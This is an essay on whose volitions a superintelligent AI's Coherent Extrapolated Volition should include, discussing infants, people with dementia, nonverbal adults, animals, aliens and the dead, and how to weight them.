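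The Arbital article's reasons for including powerless people (decency, their presence in the future, their relatives' feelings and a simple boundary) provide no method for reading a mind either. They also fit some groups better than others. Babies will live in the AI's future longer than anyone else, and most have relatives who would be furious if the AI ignored them. Members of an uncontacted tribe have few relatives outside it to complain, so the case for including them rests more on decency. But the tribe's adults, like Fred the hunter-gatherer, have fully formed wishes that the AI could at least start from.

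### Four ways to count one baby

Suppose a six-month-old baby, Ines, has parents who belong to a religious farming community that avoids most modern technology. The AI must decide whether communities like theirs may go on raising children apart from the rest of the world. Suppose also that 90% of the adults Ines could become if her parents raised her would say yes, compared with only 30% of those she could become if raised in a home picked at random from around the world.

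| Method | What Ines contributes to the decision |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate her present mind | Wishes for milk, warmth and company, and no clear view on the question |
| Extrapolate the adult she would become with her parents | 90% in favor |
| Extrapolate the adult she would become in a random home | 30% in favor |
| Let her parents act as trustees | Entirely in favor |
| Leave her out | Nothing, except as far as members of the base care about her |

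One option, perhaps the most natural, is to extrapolate the adult an infant will become. In *Give Parents the Vote*, the law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) imagine a pill that gives children the maturity, understanding and experience of much older people for a few hours on election day. They see little reason to stop a child who had taken it from voting. Extrapolation resembles the pill, but the AI would have to choose which experiences to supply, including a language, a schooling and perhaps a religion. Even Fred, an adult, could develop in many directions, and Ines has her whole upbringing ahead of her. Designers could assume the childhood she will probably have, in which case her parents would largely determine her volition, or an ideal childhood, in which case the designers' own theory of child-rearing would largely determine it.

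The AI could divide Ines's weight among her possible adult selves in proportion to their likelihood, though designers would still have to say which upbringings were possible. In keeping with the caution of the 2004 proposal, it could also count only what nearly all these adults agree on. Nearly all of them would object to having been starved or abandoned as a baby, so Ines would have a strong influence against such treatment but very little over whether communities like her parents' may stay apart.

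Alternatively, the AI could wait until Ines grows up and then extrapolate her volition. That would work for decisions that can wait eighteen years, but not for this one, because waiting would mean letting her parents raise her apart from the world, which would probably shape her answer.

### Parents as trustees

Kleinfeld and Sachs want American parents to vote on behalf of their children, who make up 23% of the country's citizens. Children are usually denied a vote because they aren't competent to use one, but an adult in a temporary coma can't vote either and is still considered a citizen. When children need surgery or have to bring a lawsuit, the law lets a parent act for them. Under the proposal, a single parent with one child would cast two votes, and two parents with one child would cast one and a half each. By Kleinfeld and Sachs' figures, parents living with children are 19% of the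 population and other adults are 58%, so these parents' share of the votes would rise from about a quarter (19 out of 77) to 42%.

Kleinfeld and Sachs think a child needs a general guardian who can decide what her interests are, so they reject having the parent act as a proxy who predicts what the child will think later. A mother would be voting on her daughter's behalf even if she voted differently from how her daughter would. Designers who copied this arrangement would give Ines's weight to her parents without adding anything from her own mind. They could have the AI extrapolate the parents' judgment of what is good for Ines, separately from what the parents want for themselves, but the two would be hard to separate on the question of whether the parents may raise her as they like.

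A parent's proxy vote also lasts only until the child reaches voting age, whereas Ines's parents would speak for her permanently if the AI extrapolated the values of its base only once.

Leaving children out would not be neutral, because it would share their weight among all adults. American elections already do something similar. Officials count children when they draw electoral districts, so a childless adult in a district full of children gains influence from their presence. Kleinfeld and Sachs write that other people already vote for children, but "we just insist that they be strangers". Kleinfeld and Sachs's main evidence that strangers neglect children is that American schools stayed closed during the COVID pandemic after bars and restaurants had reopened, even once it was clear that the closures harmed children, especially the poorest. That is suggestive, but officials were also weighing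 the health of teachers and grandparents, and extrapolated adults would presumably be better informed than voters in 2020. Children may need direct inclusion less than other outsiders do, since every adult has been a child and many love one. They need it most where adults' interests conflict with their own, as Ines's may.

### Excluding a seventeen-year-old and including Margo

Bostrom's adults-only starting list would leave out a thoughtful seventeen-year-old and keep an adult who can no longer follow a conversation. Political theorists have noticed the same inconsistency in voting law. *Disenfranchisement and the Capacity/Equality Puzzle* (2020) argues that a theory of voting can keep at most two of three attractive claims: that votes express political equality, that children lack the capacity to vote, and that every adult should have a vote. If lack of capacity can override equality, some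 adults should lose their votes; otherwise, children should gain them. The paper nevertheless defends excluding children, on more complicated egalitarian grounds. In *Democracy and disenfranchisement*, López-Guerra (2014) concludes that blanket exclusion of either minors or mentally impaired people is unjustified.

*Is child disenfranchisement justified?* finds that only arguments from political incompetence might justify excluding children, and that even these don't justify an age limit. Competence tests are easier to justify in theory but may be hard to run. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes has little use for such tests, but it needs a set of wishes to start from, and a person with dementia may have two, one from before the illness and one from the present.

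The best-known example is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know. She seemed unable to remember names and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, yet Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had once signed an advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide. In it, she refused everything but palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life would lack things she considered essential, including self-awareness. In the version that *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* discusses, she no longer identifies with this instruction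 when she catches pneumonia, and her doctors must decide whether to treat her.

Dworkin thinks they should follow the directive. He distinguishes a person's enjoyment of her experiences from her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole good. Margo could judge her life as a whole when she made the directive but no longer can, so he thinks her earlier decision keeps its authority even if it conflicts with her present desires.

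Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who answered Dworkin in 1995, objects that Margo has become a new person to whom the directive no longer applies. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a related view, that patients' interests depend on the capacities they have now, so it makes no sense to say that a loss of dignity or privacy harms someone who can't be aware of it. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's account of what gives people reason to care about their own futures. It argues that a patient with dementia has weak ties at best to her earlier self, so the directive has correspondingly little authority. McMahan, however, sides with Dworkin.

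In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things. The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) summarizes valuing, in her view, as caring about something in a sustained and meaningful way, which doesn't require a grasp of one's life as a whole. One of her examples is a patient who badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security, which he also values. Protecting the money would serve the patient's own present values. This is very close to giving Fred box B, and suggests that an AI could extrapolate a patient's volition without restoring the person he used to be.

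The same method might work for older children. Hirsch (2023) groups young children with patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's, and argues that some people in both groups can express what is important to them, not just what they want. The method would not work for Ines, and it may not work for Margo. Jaworska's argument supports treating Margo's pneumonia only if she still values something, whereas for Dresser it could be enough that she enjoys her days.

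### What a better-informed Margo would want

Much of the knowledge Margo lacks is about her own past, so an AI that supplied it would recreate someone like the woman who signed the directive, which seems to favor Dworkin. But the recreated Margo would also know what her contented years with dementia had been like, which the signer could only imagine. She might withdraw the directive, or she might be as appalled as she had expected. The directive would then be evidence of her volition, as Fred's request for box A is evidence of his, and it could be mistaken in the same way.

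Dresser could reply that the earlier Margo no longer exists, so the AI would be consulting one person about another's life. This objection is strong when deciding whether to let the present Margo die. It is weaker when the AI is combining volitions about the long-term future, because Margo now has no wishes about most of that, and using her earlier values there would not override anything she wants. Her earlier values can conflict with her present wishes only over things she still cares about or enjoys, such as her book, company and perhaps staying alive. Designers could use her earlier values for her contribution to the base and her present wishes for decisions about her care.

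A powerful AI might also be able to cure Margo. Dworkin's example depends on her dementia being "serious and permanent", a phrase *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) quotes from his book. A directive written for an incurable illness is a poor guide to what she would want if she could recover.

### Enhancing a mind that was never typical

Theo, another invented case, is forty and has never spoken. He loves swimming, music and his sister's company, and he hates noisy rooms. The AI cannot consult the views of an earlier, more able Theo, and unlike Ines, he will not grow into someone who can discuss the future. The AI could enhance its model of his mind until the model had opinions, but those opinions might not be his.

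Hershenov (2016) argues that moral status depends on the healthy life that a being of our kind is designed to live, even if the individual has never shown any rationality. He is writing about dignity and assisted suicide, but the same idea might support the enhanced model by letting designers treat the enhanced Theo as the person Theo was meant to be. However, there would be at least as many enhanced Theos as there are adult versions of Ines. The AI would have to invent their language, memories and convictions, and those inventions could determine the result more than anything in Theo did.

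An enhanced Theo might also see little value in his old life. A commenter on the Arbital article raises a similar objection from the philosopher David Sobel, that a perfected version of a person might recommend death because the person's actual life would look hopeless compared with its own. The commenter suggests adding only knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time and resources. This allows a great deal of extrapolation for most people but almost none for Theo.

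The AI would then have to stay close to the mind Theo has, correcting his mistakes about how to get what he wants, as with the truck. It would find that he wants water, music, quiet and his sister, and has no wishes about distant galaxies. How well these few wishes protect him depends on the aggregation rule. Under majority vote, he would abstain on nearly everything and could easily lose the few votes that mattered to him. Under the parliamentary model, his delegate could use all his bargaining power on those few things. Kleinfeld and Sachs would let court-appointed guardians vote for adults who lack mental capacity, so a guardian could use any leftover bargaining power, but the choices would be the guardian's.

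Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson reject the idea that good care can replace citizenship, and their reasoning also applies to the view that Theo needs good care but no place in the base. In the 3:16 AM interview *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, Kymlicka points out that tests of reason, language and moral self-regulation have at various times excluded children, people with cognitive disabilities, women and the poor. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), in which he and Donaldson argue for the citizenship of domesticated animals, treats citizenship as more than compassionate care, stewardship and basic rights. On that view, kind treatment would not make Theo a member. Anderson (2012), in *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote*, reads the United Nations disability convention of 2006 as making it a human rights violation to restrict voting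 because of disability, though he notes that nearly all member states still restricted the vote on grounds such as age and mental capacity. These arguments support including Theo, and including him would take very little from other members, since he wants so few things. They don't settle how far an AI may change him in order to find out what he thinks.

### Frozen patients, embryos and divided brains

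Cryonics organizations preserve people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The Arbital article would include these people if they are retrievable, but nobody knows whether any of them are. A retrievable patient would resemble the citizen in a coma, an adult who has formed wishes but can't currently express them. Designers could instruct the AI to include any patient whose brain still held enough information for revival. They would have to define revival narrowly, or the AI might also include people it could reconstruct only from their letters and photographs.

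Patients in a permanent vegetative state, whom Bostrom mentions, are an easier case than Margo in one respect, because they have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones.

An embryo has neither present nor earlier wishes, so the AI could only appoint a trustee for it or extrapolate the adult it would become. A frozen embryo will become an adult only if someone implants it, so its position is much like that of a child not yet conceived. An embryo can also split into twins in about its first two weeks, so the AI might not know how many adults to extrapolate.

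If each hemisphere of a split-brain patient counted with full weight, a surgeon could double a person's influence by cutting the connection between the hemispheres. Dividing one weight between the two hemispheres would prevent this. The AI could also model the patient with the connection restored, so that each hemisphere knew what the other knew. Any remaining disagreement would then be like the mixed feelings other people have.

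## Should animals be counted directly or protected through human concern?

Theo belongs to a base of all living humans even though he has few wishes and no opinions about distant galaxies. A pig also has few wishes and would live under the same AI, but Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's starting lists both leave pigs out. Unless the base's members later chose to admit them, the AI would protect pigs only as far as humans cared about them.

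### How far human concern reaches

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences, which they learn from human behavior. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggested that this might be enough to protect animals, because people have some concern for their well-being and a machine would act on that concern less short-sightedly than people do. He also doubted that humans had reason to build a machine that cared more about animals than they did. He may be right about what people would agree to build, but that doesn't show how well the machine would treat animals.

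The Arbital article relies on a small group opposed to cruelty to prevent it by bargaining. This assumes that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, presumably because it could make meat without them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each person has ten points to spend across ten questions, and that two out of every 100 people spend all ten on ending factory farming. The other 98 have excellent meat from other sources and spend a tenth of a point each on keeping the farms. The opponents of factory farming then win, 20 points to 9.8.

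The same two people would do much worse if they spent their points on helping wild animals. Most wild animals die young, many from hunger, disease or predators, and an AI might be able to change that. But many people love wild nature as it is. If the other 98 spent one point each on leaving it alone, the two would account for only about 17% of the points spent, like the supporters of wild star systems in the earlier example. Human concern therefore protects animals best where people no longer want anything that harms them.

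Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, draws a similar distinction. He argues that advanced AI might make animal farming obsolete whatever people think of farming, because raising a whole animal to use parts of it is inefficient, but that nobody would save money by relieving suffering in the wild. He wrote in March 2026 for EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), in which members of a website for the effective altruism movement debated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. He gave this a probability of about 30%, counting the outcome as good only if animals had clearly better lives than today and more good experiences than bad ones. Another contributor, in *My position statement*, reported 50% agreement with the claim, partly because AGI would give people the means to act on a wish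 to help animals.

These are rough personal judgments, and Eckerström Liedholm's is a poor guide to CEV because CEV would extrapolate people's present values instead of adopting them as they are. He thinks an AI that goes well for humans will most likely follow something close to the average person's present values, which permit factory farming. His main worry is that an AI aligned with those values would largely disregard animals, and he finds it plausible that the values would become permanent. But he allows that people with more wealth and leisure might come to care about more animals.

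### Extrapolating every sentient being

In 2023 the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed that the AI should extrapolate the volition of every sentient being it could affect, meaning any being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret calls this proposal Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

Moret compares the usual version of CEV with two others. One extrapolates only the values of the head of the company that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only men's values. On reflection, the company head or the men might conclude that everyone's interests matter equally. But there is a real chance that they would not, and everyone whose values were left out would then suffer. For that reason, hardly anyone would accept either version if they could have ordinary CEV. Moret argues that animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV.

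He thinks animals' position is worse, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them, and women resemble men far more than hens do. He also asks the reader to imagine a world in which men had treated women as humans treat farmed animals, confining them in misery and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. Anyone in that world would have less confidence in men's extrapolated volitions than people in our world do. Factory farming should likewise lower our confidence in what idealized humans would do for animals.

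Factory farming is evidence against relying on human concern to protect animals, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. Many people who buy cheap chicken know little about how the bird lived, and some who know would rather not think about it. Extrapolation should remove both the ignorance and the evasion, along with the need for cheap protein. But many people have seen footage of factory farms and still eat chicken, so ignorance is not the whole explanation. The comparison with a men-only base also overlooks that an AI could extrapolate women's volitions in the same way as men's, a practical difference from animals.

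Moret's most urgent argument is about suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has ever contained. A civilization might fill other planets with wildlife because people find it beautiful, or contaminate them with microbes that eventually evolve into animals. It might also run detailed simulations of nature or create digital minds that suffer. Moret thinks animals and digital minds are more likely than humans to be the victims of such a disaster. Wild populations keep reproducing without anyone's help, whereas humans in misery would organize, resist or stop having children. Humans can also say that they are suffering, so nobody could harm them on that scale without noticing. He concludes that even a small chance of such an outcome is a strong reason to include its potential victims in the base, where their wish not to suffer would count against it.

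That conclusion follows if inclusion is the best way to lower the risk. An AI could also have a rule against spreading or creating animals whose lives would be mostly suffering. The rule would not require anyone to extrapolate animals' values, and it would apply before the animals existed, whereas under Moret's proposal beings join the base only when they come into existence.

Designers don't have to be certain that a being is sentient before including it. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what might harm someone. This is his answer to the Arbital article's warning that people could be mistaken about whether mammals matter. The principle is a plausible reason for care, but other things are not equal when the AI hands out votes, because each vote for something that feels nothing takes influence from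 beings that do feel. Giving every beetle a say in the future is a much bigger commitment than making the small effort to step around one in case it can suffer.

### Would an extrapolated squirrel still represent squirrels?

Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want after extrapolation, but he argues that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. In both cases, the AI would model the mind, improve the model, and see what the improved mind would prefer.

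Moret also considers an objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that CEV would replace people with enhanced versions of themselves. He answers that the AI would change only its models, and that even if it went on to enhance the real beings, they could survive under conditions he borrows from Bostrom. The changes should be gradual, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave memories, basic desires and relationships largely intact. People would also have to choose each step. A squirrel can't choose, so Moret follows two other philosophers in asking instead that the changes not weaken its control over its own life.

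This may show that a squirrel could survive becoming clever, but not that the clever model would represent the actual squirrel's wishes. If the AI gave the model language, knowledge of physics and a million years to think, the model might still like nuts, but its opinion about settling Mars would come almost entirely from what the AI had added. Extrapolating Fred is different because he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the AI can use that hope to help decide which changes count as improvements. A squirrel has no idea of a better self that the AI could use in this way. By Yudkowsky's measure of distance, its extrapolated volition would be as far away as possible, because no explanation could ever make the actual squirrel understand it.

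A much more modest extrapolation, like the one that suits Theo, might work for animals. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) gives the example of animals that lick and scratch their wounds. A dog licking its wound wants relief and doesn't know that licking can make the wound worse. An AI that stopped the licking would be giving the dog box B. The article suggests letting AI systems learn what animals want from the raw data of animal welfare science, such as what animals seek out or avoid, their stress hormones, facial expressions and movements. It recommends raw data over human conclusions because people who want meat, leather or land are biased interpreters.

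The article concedes that such methods would mostly reveal what an individual animal wants for itself. They would not produce a view about how other creatures should live. Different animals' wants also conflict. A lion wants to eat a zebra that wants to escape, and no amount of data about either animal will show what the AI should do.

If designers extrapolate a squirrel's values only slightly, the squirrel would want food, warmth and safety from hawks, and would have no preference about nearly everything else. Extrapolating much further could produce preferences on every question before the AI, but designers would have little reason to regard those preferences as a squirrel's.

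### Chickens, ants and equal votes

Moret answers the worry in the Arbital article about animal god-emperors by arguing that the animals suffering under them would have votes too. Escaping intense pain is probably any creature's strongest wish, so a plan with vast numbers of victims would face overwhelming opposition. He gives the same answer to the worry that predators would bring violent goals into the base, and considers the remaining risk negligible.

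This is a good reply about suffering, at least if the aggregation rule gives weight to how strongly beings want things. But it doesn't protect humans from a painless outcome that leaves out most of what they value. If extrapolated hens wanted a planet of contented hens with a few humans to look after them, nobody would be in agony, but the hens could greatly outnumber the people who missed cities and music.

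How badly depends on which animals count. Roughly 27 billion chickens are alive, according to statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, and van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's soils contain about 440 quintillion nematodes, which are tiny worms. The table adds each group separately to eight billion humans. One column weights every individual equally, and the other weights individuals by neuron count, using round figures of 86 billion for a human, 220 million for a chicken, 250,000 for an ant and 300 for a nematode.

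| Animals added to the base | Humans' share, equal weight per head | Humans' share, weighted by neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 23% | 99% |
| Ants | 0.00004% | 12% |
| Soil nematodes | 0.000000002% | 0.5% |

If every human and animal had equal weight, chickens alone would have a large majority over humans, and ants would leave humans with almost no influence. Even if designers thought ants had only a 1% chance of being sentient and cut their weight to match, ants would still outweigh humans by 25,000 to 1. Eckerström Liedholm describes a similar worry, which Dearnaley calls the "tyranny of the tiny". An AI that counted every creature might treat human extinction as minor collateral damage in making a better world for copepods, which are tiny crustaceans.

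Moret does not say that every sentient being should have equal weight, and his proposal may fail if they do. But the neuron column shows how hard it is to find a measure that gives acceptable results for every species. Weighting by neurons gives chickens almost no influence, yet ants together still outweigh humans.

Designers could give each species an equal vote instead. Among mammals, humans would then have one vote in about 6,500, while rodents and bats, which make up roughly 60% of mammal species, could outvote all the others if they agreed. The result would also depend on how biologists classify animals. They long treated the giraffe as one species, but many now recognize four, which would give giraffes four votes instead of one.

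A more careful approach would weight each species by what its members can experience. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated the range of welfare that different animals can have, from the worst possible life to the best. Its middle estimate for a chicken was about a third of the human range. At that weight, 27 billion chickens would count for as much as nine billion humans, slightly more than the number of humans alive. The estimates are very uncertain, and they concern how much an animal can gain or lose, not how much say it should have in running the world.

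Someone would have to choose how much weight each species gets, and each option has a problem. If the designers chose, they would be writing a disputed moral theory into the AI. If the AI asked idealized humans, those who didn't care about animals could set every other species' weight to zero, and animals would again depend on human concern. Animals could help set the weights only after someone had decided how much their opinions counted.

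The danger of being outvoted also depends on how far the AI extrapolates. Lightly extrapolated chickens would not want to rule anyone. Under a parliamentary rule they would use all their bargaining power to get food, space and safety. A rich civilization could mostly provide these, though there are so many chickens that they might still want a great deal of land. The god-emperors become possible only if the AI gives animals opinions about everything, and it would have to invent those opinions.

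### What separates a pig from an infant

A base of all living humans includes Ines, who is six months old, and Theo, who has never spoken. A pig can remember where it found food, recognize its companions and try to avoid pain. If having experiences and wants is enough to include Ines and Theo, it seems enough to include the pig, while requiring the ability to reason about the future would exclude all three. Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, though "the argument from overlapping capacities" is a less insulting name.

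One reply is that Ines will grow into someone who can reason. That distinguishes her from the pig, but it doesn't distinguish Theo, who will never be able to reason. Hershenov's view covers Theo by considering the healthy life that a being of his kind is designed to live. But it is not obvious why other humans' abilities should decide how an AI treats him. His belonging to a kind also gives the AI nothing to extrapolate. If the AI looks for wants, it will find that Theo wants water, music and his sister, and that the pig wants mud, food and company.

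Another reply is based on relationships. Theo has a sister, and humans may owe one another a loyalty that they don't owe to pigs, much as parents owe more to their own children. But an orphan with no relatives belongs in the base as much as Theo does, and many dogs have families that love them. Relationships can also count in animals' favor. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that domesticated animals should be citizens, partly because humans brought them into human society and made them dependent on it. That argument would cover pigs and dogs, but not squirrels.

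A more practical reply is that the boundary is easy to apply. If designers chose beings by their abilities, they would have to test everyone, and people like Theo would be the first to fail. Including every human without a test protects the most vulnerable people. This is a good reason to include all humans, but designers could also include chimpanzees, or every mammal, without testing any people.

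One possible reply is that people like Theo are few, while pigs and chickens are many. Including Theo takes almost no influence away from the other members, but including 27 billion chickens could take away their control. That is a reason to limit how much weight chickens get, but it doesn't show that they should get none.

Someone could accept the argument and exclude Ines and Theo along with the pig, leaving all three to the kindness of the members. This would be consistent, but the Arbital article rejects it for humans out of decency toward the powerless. Moret answers that decency also requires including powerless animals. He adds that including powerless humans seems natural only because society has learned to take them seriously. If people had drawn up the list a few centuries ago based on what felt acceptable, they would have left out many humans.

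The Arbital article proposes that people who care about animals use their own bargaining power to protect them. This is fair between the people, but whether it is fair to the animals depends on whether animals have a claim of their own. If they do, their supporters must use their bargaining power to secure something the animals were already owed.

### Trustees, interests and a guaranteed floor

Moret gives reasons in favor of his version but doesn't claim that anyone should try to build it, and he describes two risks that might outweigh those reasons. First, an AI that almost succeeded in caring about all sentient beings could be worse than one that was never designed to care about them. For example, it might create enormous numbers of digital minds because it valued them, but fail to notice that they were suffering. Second, trying to include animals against the wishes of powerful people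 could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Eckerström Liedholm adds that making an AI follow idealized values is probably much harder than making it obedient, so advocates who push for the ideal version could raise the risk that things go badly for everyone.

Several designs would give animals protection beyond human goodwill without giving each animal a vote. One is to appoint trustees with a fixed share of the weight, so that ants or nematodes can't dominate through their numbers. Suppose the AI adds five delegates for animals for every hundred people, and each delegate spends all ten of its points on helping wild animals. Together with the two people who do the same, they spend 70 points, against the 98 that the other people spend on leaving nature alone. The share of these points that goes to helping rises from about 17% to 42%.

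The trustees would need instructions, though. A trustee for wild animals might want to end predation, or might think that lions should be left to hunt. Anima International, an animal advocacy organization, warns that some animals' sense of what matters to them may be quite alien to ours. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* argues that AI systems would make better custodians than humans, who know too little about animal welfare and profit from neglecting it. But someone would still have to tell an AI custodian whether to end predation, and decide how much weight it should get.

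Another design counts animals' interests without extrapolating their volitions. The AI would estimate how well each animal's life was going and include the result among its goals. It would not have to invent opinions for animals on matters they cannot understand, such as Mars. Valentini's point that people can be owed consideration without being owed a say suggests that consideration might be all that animals are owed. The AI would still need some way to decide how much weight animals' interests should get. If it measured only suffering, it could also end up killing animals painlessly, because that is the quickest way to end their suffering. The 2021 article proposes giving weight to animals' interest in staying alive to prevent this.

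A guaranteed floor would forbid the AI to treat animals below some standard, whatever the members of the base wanted. The 2021 article compares it to human rights, which people with very different values have agreed on. In *AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Peter Singer, Moret and two co-authors argue for at least a basic level of concern, because people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice. According to PhilPeople, they explained in a 2026 reply to critics that they chose a basic level for practical reasons and that some uses of AI call for more. They were discussing how companies should train AI systems, which already involves rules of this kind to a small extent. Eckerström Liedholm notes that the document the AI company Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude now mentions animal welfare.

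A floor on how animals are treated answers the argument from astronomical suffering more directly than giving animals votes does. It doesn't depend on how many animals there are or on what their idealized values would be. How much it limits the AI depends mainly on whether it requires the AI to avoid causing suffering or to relieve all the suffering it finds. An AI could refrain from seeding other planets with wildlife and give up very little, but rescuing every insect on Earth might take most of its capacity.

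The designers would have to write the floor before anyone had been extrapolated, and Yudkowsky would object that this builds their present opinions into the future. If they set it too high, idealized humans could not correct the mistake. That is a reason to make it narrow, for instance by covering only severe suffering that the AI itself would cause, and to leave everything else to the members. A narrow floor would do little for wild animals that go hungry, but it would protect animals from the outcomes Moret fears most, even if idealized humans did not care about animals.

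### Minds elsewhere in the universe

If the AI sent probes to other stars, it might find creatures there. Moret's rule would include any that it could affect and that had a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The Arbital article discusses a much larger class, all the intelligent beings that probably exist somewhere, even in other universes, and gives three reasons to leave them out. Many of them might have volitions as alien as those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae typically eat other insects alive. Extrapolated humans can add them later if that is a good idea. And because these beings aren't here, they can't withdraw their political support if they are left out.

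The first two reasons are also the article's reasons against including mammals, and they have the same strengths and weaknesses here. The third is even less of a moral argument about aliens than about cows. A civilization that hasn't heard of humanity can't object to anything, but neither can an uncontacted tribe, and the article includes uncontacted tribes.

The argument from overlapping capacities is stronger for intelligent aliens than for pigs. An alien who could write poetry and plan for its grandchildren would have every capacity that people cite to justify excluding animals, and far more of them than Ines has, so only its species would separate it from the members of the base. The AI could also extrapolate the alien's volition more faithfully than a squirrel's, because the alien would have ideals to guide the process.

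Extrapolating aliens that nobody has met would require the AI to guess what they were like and how many of them existed, and the guess about numbers could decide the outcome. If it thought there was a 1% chance of a civilization of a hundred trillion people within reach, and counted them by expected number, they would have a trillion votes to humanity's eight billion. The AI would be making up the values behind those votes, as it would the squirrel's opinion on Mars. A floor wouldn't require these guesses. It could forbid the AI to destroy or enslave any civilization it came across, and leave the question of votes until the AI found one.

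Yudkowsky's test of giving advice to a hostile team gives humans a selfish reason to take the question seriously. Another species somewhere may be building its own superintelligence and deciding whose volitions to extrapolate. If humans could send it one piece of advice, they would ask to be included in the base, or at least for a rule against harming anyone else the machine might find. They would hardly recommend a base of "all living members of the species that builds the machine".

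## Should the wishes of the dead count?

The dead resemble the living far more than pigs or aliens do. An AI could extrapolate many of them as it would extrapolate Fred, by starting from human wishes and ideals. Some of the dead also helped the project along. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who died in 2009, wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines. The Arbital article accepts both points but still leaves the dead out.

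### Szilard will not complain

According to the article, "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. If it would be nice or fair to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, a supermajority of extrapolated living people can add him later, and he can't object in the meantime.

This is mostly a political reason. Szilard's silence shows only that ignoring him is safe, and ignoring an uncontacted tribe is safe too. The article also appeals to decency toward the tribe, but that is only an intuition that ignoring the dead is less bad. The tribe's presence in the future is a principled reason, because people who must live with a result have a claim on it that Szilard lacks. But CEV doesn't count only people's wishes about their own futures. A ninety-year-old woman who wants distant galaxies left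 wild gets full weight, even if she will die long before any probe reaches them.

One advantage of letting the living decide whether to include the dead is that Szilard will not suffer while they make up their minds, as a pig outside the base might. But every living member would lose influence if the dead were included, so the people deciding have a stake in saying no.

### Can anything harm the dead?

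If present events can be good or bad for Szilard, he has something at stake in what the AI does. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) explains that whether they can depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, nothing can harm a person who no longer feels anything. But if it matters whether people get what they want, harm after death looks possible, as in Heathwood's example of Zed, whose survivors bury him although he wanted to be cremated.

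Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued in 1984 that people can be harmed after they die. A central argument for this view is that living people can be harmed by things they never experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man who never learns that his friends betray and mock him. Most people think this is bad for him. If a harm doesn't have to be experienced, then death shouldn't rule out harm just because it ends experience.

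Ernest Partridge had already rejected this reasoning in 1981, in reply to Feinberg's earlier papers. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote, in a passage that opens *The interests of the dead*. An interest has to belong to somebody, and after a death there is nobody left to have it. Partridge agreed that either the betrayed man and the dead man are both harmed or neither is. He concluded that if the betrayal makes no difference to the living man's life, it doesn't harm him, though it is still wrong.

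Feinberg and Pitcher answer that the victim is the living Zed. While he was alive he had a wish that was going to fail, and the burial makes this true of him. Critics object that the burial would have to cause something in the past. Heathwood thinks it wouldn't, and gives the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette today and says it is her last. If she smokes again in five years, she makes it true that today's cigarette was not her last, but she doesn't change anything that happened today. Frugé argues instead that people can have well-being even after they die.

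A case from Richard Brandt poses a harder problem for the defenders. His six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on the day he turns fifty. If the son no longer wants to by then, nobody needs to take him. The dead no longer want anything, so perhaps nobody needs to attend to their old wishes either. Defenders can reply that Zed, unlike the boy, never changed his mind. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because the old wish would seem just as irrelevant if the son had lost it by hitting his head.

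Partridge still thought people should honor wills and promises, because the living care about what will happen after they die and can rely on their own wills only if people keep honoring wills. If he is right, the reasons for respecting the dead all come from the living, and an AI that served only the living would already take account of those reasons. If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, the dead have a stake of their own, though perhaps in only a few things.

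### A grave, a house and a religion

Suppose a woman named Agnes died in 1890. She wanted her grave to be left undisturbed, her house to go to her niece, and the whole world to become Christian. The first two wishes concern her own affairs, but the third concerns everybody.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat such wishes differently. He imagined meeting a stranger who has a disease that is probably fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. If only wishes about a person's own life affect how well that life goes, digging up Agnes's grave could harm her but a secular future could not. A missionary who had spent forty years making converts would have a better claim than Agnes, because the missionary had worked for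 the future of Christianity.

The law also distinguishes between wishes, though somewhat differently. It lets people direct their wealth after death, but a widow who promised her dying husband never to remarry may legally break the promise, as Barry Lam notes in *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead* (Blog of the APA, 2017). People running a company don't feel bound by what its dead founder wanted, either.

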